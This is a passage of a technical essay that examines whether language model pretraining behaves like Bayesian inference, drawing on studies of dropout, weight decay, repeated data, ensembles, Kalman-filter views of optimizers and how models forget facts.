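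Measuring the difference required far more images than the standard datasets contain, so they used a diffusion model to generate 6 million images resembling CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and labelled them with a classifier that was 98.5% accurate. In the Real World, networks trained on 50,000 of these images for 100 epochs. In the Ideal World, the same networks trained once on 5 million images, with the same number of steps and learning rate schedule. Both runs stopped early if the Real World training error fell to 1%, because the Real World network would then have almost nothing left to learn, while the Ideal World network would keep improving.

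Nakkiran and colleagues compared the networks by soft-error, which is one minus the probability given to the correct class. Across 500 randomly chosen convolutional networks with between 70,000 and 5.5 million parameters, soft-errors in the two worlds often agreed to within 3%. They also agreed closely on photographs of dogs and birds, where the Real World trained on 10,000 images for 120 epochs. The Ideal World was only approximate in that test, because it made up to eight passes over 155,000 images.

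Nakkiran and colleagues compared a convolutional network with 6.6 million parameters to a fully connected network with 1.17 billion, which can compute every function that the smaller one can. Both fitted 50,000 training images almost perfectly, but the convolutional network did much better on new images. Under the posterior picture, the explanation would be the convolutional network's prior, which gives more weight to functions that suit images. Nakkiran and colleagues instead point out that the convolutional network also learns much faster from fresh images, and that each network's test error was nearly the same whether it trained repeatedly on the 50,000 images or only on fresh ones.

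The two explanations are compatible. Something about the architecture must make certain functions faster to learn, and the share of weight space they occupy may be part of the reason. But learning speed is meaningful even for a model that never fits its training data, whereas the original version of the posterior picture only compares functions that fit the data perfectly.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested image classifiers, not language models, and they don't claim that the two worlds produce identical networks. The test loss, unlike the soft-error, differed drastically between the worlds because the weights kept growing in the Real World and the predictions became overconfident. In a linear regression with 1,000 dimensions and 20 examples, the Ideal World did far better than the Real World. The bootstrap error also grew when the training set was small or when they left out data augmentation,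 which varies the images at random.

### Dropout in a single pass

Techniques for preventing overfitting should be of little use in single-pass training. Many of them have a Bayesian interpretation, so their effect on pretraining gives some evidence about the influence of the prior.

Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each training step, and some researchers interpret it as approximate Bayesian inference. BERT, GPT-2 and T5, language models from 2018 and 2019, all used a rate of 0.1. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) suggested setting dropout to zero during the first epoch and raising it only if the data had to be repeated. Developers later largely stopped using dropout in pretraining.

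In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) tested whether leaving out dropout improves single-epoch pretraining. They trained BERT, which fills in masked words, and two Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, using dropout rates from 0 to 0.3. Some runs used dropout only for the first 35% of training, because an earlier study had found that this helps networks that fit their data too poorly. The models trained without dropout had the lowest loss on held-out text. The Pythia models without dropout were also better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. After fine-tuning, BERT without dropout answered questions more accurately, but was only marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. In the larger Pythia model, a rate of 0.15 did less damage than 0.3. These results fit Aitchison's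 argument, but the models were too small to show whether dropout would do the same harm at the scale of current systems.

### Weight decay in a single pass

Weight decay is harder to dismiss, because developers still use it in most pretraining runs, usually with a coefficient of 0.1. At convergence under plain gradient descent, it corresponds to a Gaussian prior on the weights. With n training tokens, a prior with standard deviation σ adds a penalty of ‖w‖²/(2nσ²) to the average loss per token, equivalent to a weight decay coefficient of 1/(nσ²). For σ = 0.02 and 15 trillion tokens, the coefficient would be about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The usual optimizer, AdamW, applies weight decay separately from its rescaled gradients, so this number is not directly comparable with 0.1, but the standard setting clearly doesn't come from such a calculation.

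Several experiments have found a small benefit from weight decay in single-pass training. Hoffmann and colleagues, who introduced the Chinchilla ratio, saw it lower the training loss by about 0.02, but only after roughly 80% of the run. In *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training*, the validation loss of a 130-million-parameter model was 3.112 without weight decay, 3.096 with a coefficient of 0.2 and 3.106 with 0.5. *Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) found no lasting benefit from minibatch noise in a single pass, but a little weight decay did lower the test loss of an image classifier. The effect can be much larger when the data repeat. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that removing weight decay severely worsened the validation loss of ordinary language models trained for 96 epochs on one billion tokens.

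Neither preventing overfitting nor a prior can explain a benefit in a single pass. A prior trades some fit to the training data for more probable weights, so it can only raise the lowest training loss a network can reach. But the benefit Hoffmann and colleagues measured was a lower training loss.

D'Angelo and colleagues explain the effect of weight decay through the effective learning rate, which is the learning rate divided by the length of the weight vector. Modern networks rescale their internal signals, so doubling a layer's weights often changes its output very little. The effect of an update then depends on how far it turns the weight vector, and an update of a given size turns a longer vector less. Without weight decay, the weights grow during training, so each update turns them less than the learning rate schedule would suggest. Weight decay keeps the weights shorter and the effective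 learning rate higher.

To test this, D'Angelo and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on web text with weight decay coefficients of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. Both runs with weight decay finished with a lower training loss than the run without it. They then trained without weight decay but adjusted the learning rate at every step to match the effective rates of those two runs, and the loss followed the original curves. This worked only with 32-bit numbers, and the adjusted runs diverged in the 16-bit format common in pretraining. In a separate 16-bit test with longer texts and a higher learning rate, all three runs without weight decay diverged late in training, while those with weight decay remained stable. Weight decay therefore also improves numerical stability, a second benefit unrelated to a prior.

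The effective learning rate also explains why the gain appears late. For SGD on a simple quadratic loss, D'Angelo and colleagues use a standard bound on the excess loss after t steps, roughly

(1 − ηh)ᵗ D² + ηv,

where η is the learning rate, h the smallest curvature of the loss, D the distance from the starting point to the optimum, and v the variance of the gradient noise. These are the same two sources of error as in the example of estimating a mean. A higher effective rate shrinks the first term faster but enlarges the second, which keeps the loss high for most of the run. When the schedule finally lowers the rate, the noise fades and the faster progress becomes visible.

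Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the matching experiment more precisely in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*. With a 124-million-parameter model, they compared a run that used a weight decay of 0.1 with a run that used none but had the same effective learning rate. The losses differed by 0.0048 on average, compared with 0.011 when only the initial weights changed and 0.016 when only the order of the data changed. In another run, they let the weights grow faster near the end than a weight decay of 0.3 would have allowed, and the final loss improved, although a Gaussian prior would have favoured the smaller weights. The precision of the match depended on the architecture. When they removed one kind of normalization and fixed the adjustable scales of another, the average difference between matched runs rose from 0.0023 to 0.018.

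The prior also explains little about weight decay when data repeat. In image classifiers trained for many epochs, D'Angelo and colleagues found that runs with different learning rates could end with the same training loss and weight norm but different test errors. A Gaussian prior gives these endpoints the same posterior density. One endpoint could still have more posterior mass around it if it lay in a much larger region of good solutions, but that difference would come from the region's volume, not from the penalty on large weights.

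Han and colleagues found that a one-billion-parameter model did best with a smaller weight decay coefficient when trained on more data, as would be expected if weight decay acted as a fixed prior. The best coefficient for validation loss was 0.6 at 20 tokens per parameter, while at 140 tokens per parameter 0.1 did better than 0.3 or 1.0. But this is weak evidence for the Bayesian reading, because the same trend would follow if weight decay mainly sets how long AdamW averages over past updates.

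Weight decay could still affect properties that the loss doesn't measure. Liu, Zheng and colleagues caution that models with matching loss curves may differ in their internal representations or in how well they perform on other tasks. Han and colleagues found that stronger weight decay made it easier for a linear classifier to identify a text's topic and sentiment from a model's internal activity. A coefficient of 1.0 also roughly halved the rank of the matrices that determine how strongly tokens influence each other. Lower rank is a form of simplicity, so strong weight decay may favour simpler solutions much as a prior would. At the standard setting of 0.1, however, the matrices stayed close to full rank.

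## What changes when the data is repeated

If language models can do without priors and averaging because their training data isn't repeated, both should become useful again when a model trains on the same text many times. Researchers have tested this since 2025, mostly using models with no more than two billion parameters and datasets of a few billion tokens.

Kim and colleagues trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens of web text. The balance between prior and data is therefore very different from that in the eight-billion-parameter example. For a model with 300 million parameters, the ceiling on the complexity term, (d/2) log n, is about 14 nats per token, four times the model's loss. Its weights can store 1.08 billion bits, at 3.6 bits per parameter. The text contains about 1.03 billion bits that the model fails to predict, so the model could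 memorise practically all of it.

### What a second pass adds

A Bayesian learns nothing from reading the same data a second time. In the example with two letter models, the tilted model has a posterior probability of 0.23 after five letters, and rereading those letters doesn't change it. Wrongly counting each pass as new evidence would raise the probability to 0.43 after two passes and 0.999 after ten.

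Neural networks do improve on a second pass. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that up to about four passes were nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text. Their formula equates R passes over U distinct tokens with

U × (1 + R\*(1 − e^(−(R−1)/R\*)))

fresh tokens. They estimated R\* at about 15.4, so even endless repetition would be worth no more than 16.4 times the original data.

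Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters on repeated text, then looked up how much fresh text would have given the same loss in a single pass. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. With eight passes, the average value of a repeated token fell to zero or below at 5 training tokens per parameter, but only to about 0.65 at 300 tokens per parameter.

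The large benefit of the second pass is hard to reconcile with the posterior picture. Repetition leaves the posterior unchanged, so if one pass produced a draw from it, a second pass would produce another draw with the same expected loss. Instead, the second pass lowered the loss nearly as much as new text would have. Chai and Xiong gave each run its own learning rate schedule, so the learning rate had also come down by the end of the single-pass runs. After one pass, these models had learned much less from their data than they could have.

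For linear regression, the size of this shortfall is known. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, analysed SGD with the best constant learning rate. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, d weights trained on U examples with noise variance σ² have an excess error of approximately

σ²d log U / (8U) after one pass, and σ²d / (2U) after many.

The second value is the standard statistical limit, which a Bayesian with a nearly flat prior also reaches. With a million examples, the error after one pass is about 3.5 times this limit. Further passes close the gap and then stop helping. Because the gap grows with log U, larger datasets benefit from more passes. But if the learning rate decays suitably, a single pass comes within a constant factor of the limit.

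Yan and colleagues saw a similar trend in a 300-million-parameter language model trained at a constant learning rate on 0.2 to 2 billion distinct tokens. With one billion tokens, R passes worked as well as one pass over at least 0.75R times as much distinct data, up to about R = 5.2. This limit rose with the logarithm of the dataset size, a dependence that the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues does not include.

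The order of the repetitions also matters, although a posterior doesn't depend on the order of the data. In some runs, Chai and Xiong repeated each part of the dataset several times in a row before moving on to the next. The loss on new text was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than when they spread the same repetitions over separate passes. These runs had almost no gap between their losses on old and new text, so a small gap doesn't show that a model predicts well.

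### Where repetition starts to hurt

After enough passes over the same data, the validation loss rises again while the training loss keeps falling. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) found that validation loss was lowest after roughly 9 to 14 passes for a model with 85 million parameters trained on 10 to 100 million tokens. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the minimum after 16 passes for a model with 150 million parameters trained on 75 million tokens.

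The formula of Muennighoff and colleagues cannot describe this rise, since it never lets extra passes do harm. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, instead treat repeated tokens as fresh ones and add a penalty to the predicted loss. In its simplest form the penalty is

P × (R − 1) × d/U,

where P is a constant that they estimate from the training runs. It is zero for a single pass. Chai and Xiong arrived at nearly the same rule. Compared with fresh data and equal compute, repetition cost their models about 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte, with z = (R − 1)d/U. The ratio of parameters to distinct tokens also sets most of the ceiling on the prior's influence, so overfitting and the prior become important under the same conditions.

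The transition is gradual. Chai and Xiong place it at the number of passes where repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones. They estimate this number at 2.7 × (n/d)^0.24, where n includes the repetitions. That is four or five passes for up to 20 training tokens per parameter and about ten for 300.

Larger models tolerate less repetition if the amount of distinct text stays the same. On one billion distinct tokens, a model with 127 million parameters reached its lowest loss after about 15 passes, and one with 2 billion parameters reached it after 3.6. When Chai and Xiong increased the amount of distinct text in proportion to model size, the best number of passes on web text stayed near four.

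The effect of dataset size is less clear. Yang and colleagues found that the best number of passes fell from 14 to 9 as the corpus grew tenfold, while Kim and colleagues, like Chai and Xiong, found that more text allowed more passes. The results may differ because Yang and colleagues used a constant learning rate and no weight decay, and read the minimum off a single long run.

Yang and colleagues also developed a theory for a simplified network with fixed random features, where only the output weights are trained. At low compute, reusing data has little effect, and the loss follows the same law as in single-pass training. They call this the effectively online regime. It ends when compute reaches roughly U^(b+1), where U is the amount of unique data and b describes how quickly the features decline in importance. With b = 1.5, doubling the unique data would extend the regime to 5.7 times as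 much compute. Transformers learn their features, so this calculation doesn't give a threshold for them.

### Strong weight decay as a prior

Kim and colleagues found that, with the usual weight decay of 0.1, both extra passes over the data and extra parameters eventually raised the validation loss. Their model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and number of passes together for each model size. The best weight decay was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, for the two largest.

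With these settings, the loss fell steadily as the models grew. A fitted curve levels off at a loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model, compared with 3.75 for the best model trained in the usual way. Kim and colleagues estimate that the usual training method would need 2.29 times as much text to reach 3.43.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found a similar gain with only 100 million tokens. Tuning lowered the loss of a 257-million-parameter model from 3.88 to 3.42. They also tested diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly masked text and had seemed much less prone to overfitting. With the same strong weight decay, the diffusion models' loss fell only from 3.60 to 3.48, so most of the earlier difference between the two kinds of model came from weak regularisation of the ordinary ones.

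Lovelace and colleagues compared weight decay coefficients of 0.1 and 1.0. The stronger setting raised the single-pass loss at every compute budget, but it reduced the overfitting constant P by about 70%. With 250 million distinct tokens and enough compute, it reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 20.3, compared with 23.1 for the weaker setting. The benefit appears only when data is repeated, as one would expect if weight decay acted as a prior. The effective learning rate, which explained the small gain in single-pass training, doesn't obviously predict this.

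The best weight decay also changes with data and model size roughly as a Gaussian prior would suggest. The penalty from such a prior is proportional to 1/(Uσ²), so it should weaken as the data grow, and Kim and colleagues found lower optimal values with more text. They drew initial weights with a variance inversely proportional to the network's width. If the prior has the same variance, the penalty should grow in proportion to width. Between their smallest and largest models, the width and the best weight decay both quadrupled. They tried only values that differed by factors of two, so the agreement is only rough.

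Weight decay didn't help when Kim and colleagues continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text. This also fits the Bayesian reading, because a prior centred on zero is a poor choice for weights that already contain what the model has learned.

However, weight decay this strong almost completely erases the initial weights, which the posterior picture treats as a draw from the prior. At each step, AdamW shrinks every weight by the learning rate times the decay coefficient. The best model with 300 million parameters used a peak learning rate of 0.003 and a decay coefficient of 1.6. At those values, half of any earlier contribution to a weight disappeared within about 150 steps, less than a fifth of one pass through the data. Over all 16 passes, decay multiplied the initial weights by about e⁻³¹, compared with about 0.7 in the best run with the usual weight decay.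 With strong decay, the initial weights can affect the result only by steering the early updates. The result isn't the initial distribution conditioned on the data, although strong weight decay may act like a prior.

Data augmentation shows the same contrast between one pass and many. Chai and Xiong found that randomly varying how the text was split into tokens raised the loss by 0.021 bits per byte in a single pass but lowered it by 0.154 after 16. Chen and colleagues reduced the lowest validation loss from 4.015 to 3.841 by replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones. Their best combination added training on reversed text and on predicting tokens further ahead, and reached 3.805.

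In Bayesian terms, random replacement adds the assumption that a few wrong words in the context seldom change what comes next. Some of the gain may overlap with the gain from weight decay, since Chen and colleagues used a weight decay coefficient of only 0.033. Xu and colleagues added masked copies of the text to training that already used tuned weight decay, and this lowered the loss by at most about 0.03. They estimate that training on about 1.3 times as much text would have had the same effect.

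### Averaging several runs

The closest practical equivalent of the Bayesian model average is an ensemble of separately trained models. Kim and colleagues trained models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the data order, and averaged their logits (log probabilities before normalisation). For models with 300 million parameters, the fitted loss of an infinite ensemble was 3.34. An ensemble of just three of these models had a lower loss than the 3.43 projected for an infinitely large single model.

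Halving the weight decay and doubling the number of passes lowered the ensemble's limit to 3.27. Making the member models larger as well lowered it to 3.17. The usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match that, though this estimate depends on several successive extrapolations. The best ensemble that was trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, matched the usual recipe trained on 3.75 times as much text.

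Yang and colleagues compared an ensemble of four models with a single model twice as wide, which has as many parameters as the four combined. The ensemble's loss was 0.16 nats per token lower, but they used no weight decay, so the wider model could overfit. Kim and colleagues' results are stronger evidence for ensembles because their single models were well regularised.

The theory of Yang and colleagues explains why averaging helps more as data repeat. For squared error, the expected loss of E averaged models is

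shared error + (variance between runs) / E.

The shared error comes from what the runs have in common, including the dataset. In the simplified network, with as many parameters as examples, the variance between runs grows with the square root of training time while the shared error stays bounded. Averaging the runs therefore removes the part that grows, so an ensemble can train longer before its loss rises. In language models trained on 20 million tokens, the possible gain from averaging was nearly constant for the first six or seven passes and then grew about tenfold by the fortieth.

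This agrees with the expectation that averaging should matter more when data are scarce, but it isn't specific evidence for a posterior. Averaging the members' logits gives each token the geometric mean of their probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The geometric means sum to at most one, so rescaling never lowers them. The ensemble's loss therefore never exceeds the average loss of its members, whether or not they are samples from a posterior.

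The Bayesian model average adds probabilities, while averaging logits in effect multiplies them. Suppose one model gives the first of two possible next tokens a probability of 0.99 and another model gives it 0.5. With equal weights, the Bayesian average is 0.745, but averaging the logits gives 0.91. Logit averaging gives the confident model more influence, even if its confidence comes from overfitting.

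The ensemble members also differ for reasons that have no counterpart in a posterior. Kim and colleagues got most of the benefit of ensembling by changing only the order of the data, which helped slightly more than changing only the initial weights. They also chose the members' settings to minimize the ensemble's validation loss, which made each member worse. One such model had a loss of 3.71, compared with 3.57 for the best single model of that size, but eight of them together reached 3.32.

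The large difference between one model and eight also counts against the idea that a single trained network predicts like the model average. Kim and colleagues then trained a new model of the same size, 300 million parameters, on the original text and on text generated by the eight models, and its loss was 3.36. The architecture can therefore represent most of the averaged prediction, but ordinary training on the repeated text doesn't produce it.

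Averaging the weights of models trained from scratch failed. The average of two such models scored 35% on three tests where guessing would give about 33%. When all runs continued training from the same existing model, averaging weights worked slightly better than averaging logits. Runs that share a pretrained starting point probably stay within one region of weight space, so even a large ensemble of them would cover only a small part of a posterior.

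### How much large models repeat

The table uses Chai and Xiong's rule to estimate roughly how close large training runs are to the repeated-data regime. It covers runs with published figures and a hypothetical version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The estimates extrapolate far beyond the experiments behind the rule, which used small models without weight decay or mixtures of experts.

| Training run | Passes | Distinct tokens per parameter | z | Estimated cost in bits per byte |
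|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 300 million parameters | 16 | 0.67 | 22 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, if its 33 trillion tokens were four passes over the same text | 4 | 5.2 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| Olmo 3 7B, program code only | 3 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.0001 |
| Soofi S, average over the prepared mixture | 1.4 | 520 | 0.0008 | 0.00001 |

The estimate for Olmo 3 accounts for code making up only 7% of the training tokens. Chai and Xiong found that this kind of calculation overstates the harm from repetition when only part of the data repeats. A few sources were repeated more than the average for Soofi S, but they were small parts of a very large mixture. Neither run was close to the conditions that Kim and colleagues studied.

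Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclose little about their training data, so it isn't publicly known whether their strongest models repeat it. But the pressure to repeat is increasing. Yan and colleagues note that training sets grew from 300 billion tokens for GPT-3 to 36 trillion for Qwen3, and they cite a projection that public text could run out as early as 2028. The effects would appear first in models with many parameters per token. Four passes in the hypothetical DeepSeek run would carry a loss penalty of about 0.035 nats per token, whereas a small model trained on thousands of tokens per parameter could repeat its data several times with almost no penalty.

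If compute keeps quadrupling each year while the supply of distinct text stays fixed, a developer does best by roughly doubling both the model size and the number of passes every year. Starting from one pass at 20 tokens per parameter, the developer would reach about 5.5 passes after two and a half years, which is roughly where further compute stops lowering the loss in Chai and Xiong's fits. Strong weight decay and ensembles would raise this limit.

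## One pass of gradient descent compared with Bayesian updating

The models trained on repeated text had learned less from their first pass than they could have. The single pass isn't itself the reason, because Bayesian inference can also take examples one at a time and use each only once. The posterior after each example becomes the prior for the next:

p(θ | x₁, …, xₜ) ∝ p(θ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) × p(xₜ | θ).

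In the example with two letter models, the odds of the tilted model against the fair one start at 1 to 9. Each A multiplies them by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each B multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. After A, A, A, A, B the odds are 0.29 to 1, so the tilted model again has a probability of 0.23. The learner doesn't need to store or reread any letters, and the position of the B makes no difference.

Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, state the general rule that exact one-at-a-time updating gives the same posterior as learning from all the data at once. Such updating treats the examples as exchangeable, so their order doesn't matter. Separate documents are exchangeable because a model's total loss on them doesn't depend on which comes first, although the tokens within a text are not. Ordinary online optimization, by contrast, tends to lose what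 the model learned earlier.

### Estimating a mean one number at a time

Suppose a source emits numbers that scatter around an unknown mean with variance σ². The prior for the mean is a bell curve centred on w₀ with variance σ²/k, which carries as much information as k observations. After t observations, the posterior mean is

(k w₀ + x₁ + … + xₜ) / (k + t),

and a learner can reach it by starting at w₀ and applying

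w ← w + (xₜ − w) / (t + k)

to each number in turn. Like the earlier estimate of a mean from 1,000 numbers, this is single-pass gradient descent on the squared error, but with a learning rate of 1/(t + k). The rate shrinks because each new number is a smaller part of the total evidence.

We now replace the shrinking rate with a constant 0.01. The table shows how much each part of the history contributes to the estimate after 1,000 observations, with a prior worth k = 100.

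| Share of the final estimate | Step 1/(t + 100) | Step 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point w₀ | 9% | 0.004% |
| First 100 observations | 9% | 0.007% |
| Last 100 observations | 9% | 63% |

The prior and the early data barely affect the constant-step learner's final estimate. That estimate is about as precise as an average of 199 numbers, and more data won't make it more precise. It also depends on the order of the data. If w₀ is 0 and 500 zeros arrive before 500 ones, the estimate ends at 0.99, but in the reverse order it ends at 0.007, while the posterior mean is 0.45 in both cases.

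Dependence on order doesn't by itself rule out the posterior picture. A random data order could supply the randomness that a draw from a posterior needs, but the variance of the estimates would have to match the posterior's. If the same 1,000 numbers arrive in many random orders, the constant-step estimates have more than four times the posterior's variance. A step of about 0.0037 would make the variances match, but the starting point would then have only 2.5% of the weight in the estimate.

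### Optimizers as approximate filters

For a neural network, nobody can calculate the exact posterior. Engineers have a similar problem when they track a vehicle from noisy measurements, and they often use a Kalman filter, which keeps a Gaussian approximation of the posterior and adjusts its centre and spread after each measurement. Ollivier (2017), in *Online Natural Gradient as a Kalman Filter*, treats the network's weights as the unknown state and proves that the filter's nonlinear version is identical, at every step, to a form of gradient descent:

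w ← w − ηₜ Jₜ⁻¹ gₜ.

Here gₜ is the gradient of the loss on the new example, ηₜ is the learning rate, and Jₜ is an estimate of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly changes in the weights alter the model's predictions. This method, called natural gradient descent, moves the weights less in directions that strongly affect the predictions. The matrix ηₜJₜ⁻¹ is also the filter's estimate of the posterior covariance.

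As in the mean example, the learning rate determines how much weight the prior and earlier data get. At a rate of 1/(t + k), the prior weighs as much as k observations. A constant rate η multiplies the log-likelihood of all earlier data by 1 − η before each new example, so the weight of the prior falls exponentially. With a rate proportional to 1/√t, the filter mainly uses roughly the last √t examples.

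Ollivier also shows how to restore the prior by adding a term that pulls the parameters towards the prior's centre, much like weight decay, and adding a matching term to the Fisher matrix. This doesn't recover the exact posterior, because older data still lose weight. In the example of estimating a mean with a step of 0.01, the remembered data would count as 100 observations, so a restored prior worth 100 observations would get half the weight instead of the 9% it gets in the exact posterior.

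The equivalence with a Kalman filter is exact, but the filter only approximates Bayesian updating. It treats the network as linear near the current weights and the posterior as a single Gaussian, so it ignores other regions of weight space. For 8 billion weights, the matrix would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. A learning rate of 1/t is also often too slow in practice if training starts far from a good solution.

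Adam avoids the huge matrix by keeping separate statistics for each weight. It divides a running average of the weight's gradient by the root mean square of its past gradients. Earlier Bayesian derivations had produced a similar rule, but with the mean square instead of its root. Aitchison (2018), in *Bayesian filtering unifies adaptive and non-adaptive neural network optimization methods*, derived the root by accounting for how the best value for one weight changes as the other weights change during training. A filter that tracks each weight separately has to follow this changing value, which Aitchison models as a random walk with variance η² per step.

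Let v be the filter's variance for one weight. The information in each gradient g lowers v by about v²g², while the random walk raises it by η². These balance at v = η/√⟨g²⟩, where ⟨g²⟩ is the average squared gradient. The filter moves the weight by v times the gradient, which is Adam's update with learning rate η. The assumed random walk also pulls weights back towards zero, which produces the separate weight decay of AdamW.

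This derivation requires a quadratic loss with the same curvature for every example, and it uses squared gradients in place of the curvature. Aitchison also added momentum by hand and made the strength of weight decay a free setting. In tests on small image datasets, the resulting optimizer classified more accurately than Adam or AdamW, though plain SGD often did better than all the adaptive methods tested.

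The drift in this account comes from the approximation. The source of the data stays fixed, so a joint posterior over all the weights would not discount earlier data. Adam may therefore be a reasonable filter for a single weight while the other weights change, and still be far from the posterior for the whole network.

Both accounts reinterpret methods that keep a single set of weights. An optimizer called IVON, short for Improved Variational Online Newton, explicitly fits an approximate posterior, with a mean and a standard deviation for each weight. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, designed it to minimize the expected training loss plus a penalty for moving the distribution away from the prior. At each step, IVON draws a set of weights from the current distribution, calculates the gradient there, and uses it to update the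 means and an estimate h of each weight's curvature. The standard deviation is then

1/√(N(h + δ)),

where N is the number of training examples and the weight decay δ acts as the prior.

Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with IVON on 49.2 billion tokens of web text, using nearly the same amount of compute as AdamW. At 773 million parameters, IVON reached a perplexity of 12.6, compared with 13.0 for AdamW, a difference of 0.03 nats per token. At 125 million parameters, the perplexities were 17.9 and 18.1. Averaging the predictions of more than eight draws from the fitted distribution improved the result further. The dataset, OpenWebText, has about nine billion tokens, so these runs made more than five passes and don't show how much IVON would improve on AdamW in a single pass.

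IVON ignores correlations between weights, so its distribution can be far too narrow in directions the data don't constrain. Suppose two weights each have a prior variance of 1, and the data fix their sum to within 0.01 but don't constrain their difference. In the exact posterior, each weight still has a standard deviation of about 0.7, since one can rise as the other falls. A distribution of IVON's form gives each a standard deviation of 0.01. Both distributions fit the training data, but the second nearly excludes alternative weights that would behave differently where the data don't determine behaviour.

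### The memory of AdamW

With AdamW, a simple formula gives a rough measure of how long the weights retain past updates. If u is the rescaled gradient and δ the weight decay coefficient, each step is

w ← (1 − ηδ)w − ηu = w + ηδ(−u/δ − w).

This has the same form as the constant-step estimate of a mean, with ηδ as the step and −u/δ as the new observation. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, conclude that the weights are a moving average of past updates, with a memory of about 1/(ηδ) steps. For networks whose output doesn't change when all the weights are rescaled, they prove that only the length of this memory and the size of the first step relative to the initial weights affect the course of training.

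When the learning rate changes, as it does in most runs, each update's share of the final weights also depends on all later learning rates. *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) gives the share of update i as ηᵢδ times the product of (1 − ηⱼδ) over all later steps j. If ηδ fell as 1/t, all updates would count equally, like the observations in an exact posterior mean.

The formula gives a very different result for the learning rates of Olmo 3 7B and the usual weight decay of 0.1. At the peak learning rate, the memory is about 33,000 steps, or 2.4% of the run. The last tenth of the updates gets 37% of the total weight, and the first half gets 0.4%. The initial weights shrink to about e⁻²³ of their original size.

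Short memories of this kind can occur even in well-tuned runs. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, tuned single-pass runs and measured which memory length gave the lowest loss. The best length was about the whole run at one token per parameter, but only about a hundredth of the run at 1,000 tokens per parameter. Wang and Aitchison had found that the best memory length, measured in epochs, hardly changed with dataset size, but they trained their networks for several passes over the data.

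A Bayesian learning from a fixed source would never discard most of the evidence. But unlike in the mean example, each update in the moving average depends on the weights at the time. If weight decay erodes knowledge that the model uses often, the loss on new text rises and later gradients restore that knowledge. Knowledge from the first half of training can therefore survive after the updates that first produced it have faded. Later gradients restore rare facts less often. An old update can also become unhelpful as the weights around it change, which may be one reason a short memory works better in long runs.

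### Evidence that order matters

If a language model were drawn from a posterior that did not depend on the order of its data, its expected loss would be the same on early and late training batches. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, measured the loss of final models on their own training batches, in training order. The batches were random samples from one mixture, so early and late ones did not differ systematically in content. The study covered 600 of these loss curves, from models of 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters trained on 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter.

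Losses on early batches were close to those on unseen text. The curves dipped for later batches, often reaching their lowest point shortly before the end of training. In a run with a cyclic schedule, the model did no better on batches it had seen when the learning rate was zero than on unseen ones. Bergsma and colleagues could predict the shape of the curves from AdamW's update shares, with a correlation of about 0.98, after further reducing the influence of early updates. The dip became shallower as tokens per parameter increased, so heavily trained small models retain less of any particular batch.

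*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) tracked the forgetting of individual facts step by step. The researchers resumed the pretraining of earlier OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and inserted invented passages, such as a description of a government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, and others ten times at intervals of 100 steps, either word for word or paraphrased. The researchers measured how the probability of key phrases in 1,800 test sentences changed over training.

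The probability jumped after each exposure and then declined as training continued on other text. The share of the gain that remained fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps since the last exposure. For verbatim repeats in the middle of pretraining, the slope was 0.25, so the model lost at least half of the peak gain as the number of steps grew a hundredfold. Paraphrased passages produced a smaller initial gain that faded more slowly, with a slope of 0.21.

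Weight decay alone can't explain forgetting this fast. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and a coefficient of 0.1, it removes only about 6% of an earlier update over 2,000 steps. Most of the forgetting probably came from later updates that changed the same weights to fit other text. An exact posterior wouldn't forget a fact this way, because unrelated text isn't evidence against it. Forgetting was slower at the last checkpoint, but the difference disappeared when Chang and colleagues trained all the checkpoints at the same learning rate. Reducing the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128 made the model forget faster.

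Chang and colleagues infer a learnability threshold from these rates. If a fact reappears only after the model has lost the gain from the previous occurrence, the fact's probability never builds up, however long training continues. In the eight-billion-parameter example, the posterior started to favour storing an obscure fact after about 3,000 occurrences, wherever they fell in the data. For a model that forgets to learn the fact, those occurrences must also be close enough together. The threshold is an extrapolation from controlled insertions, and it probably varies between facts, because related text can refresh some of them.

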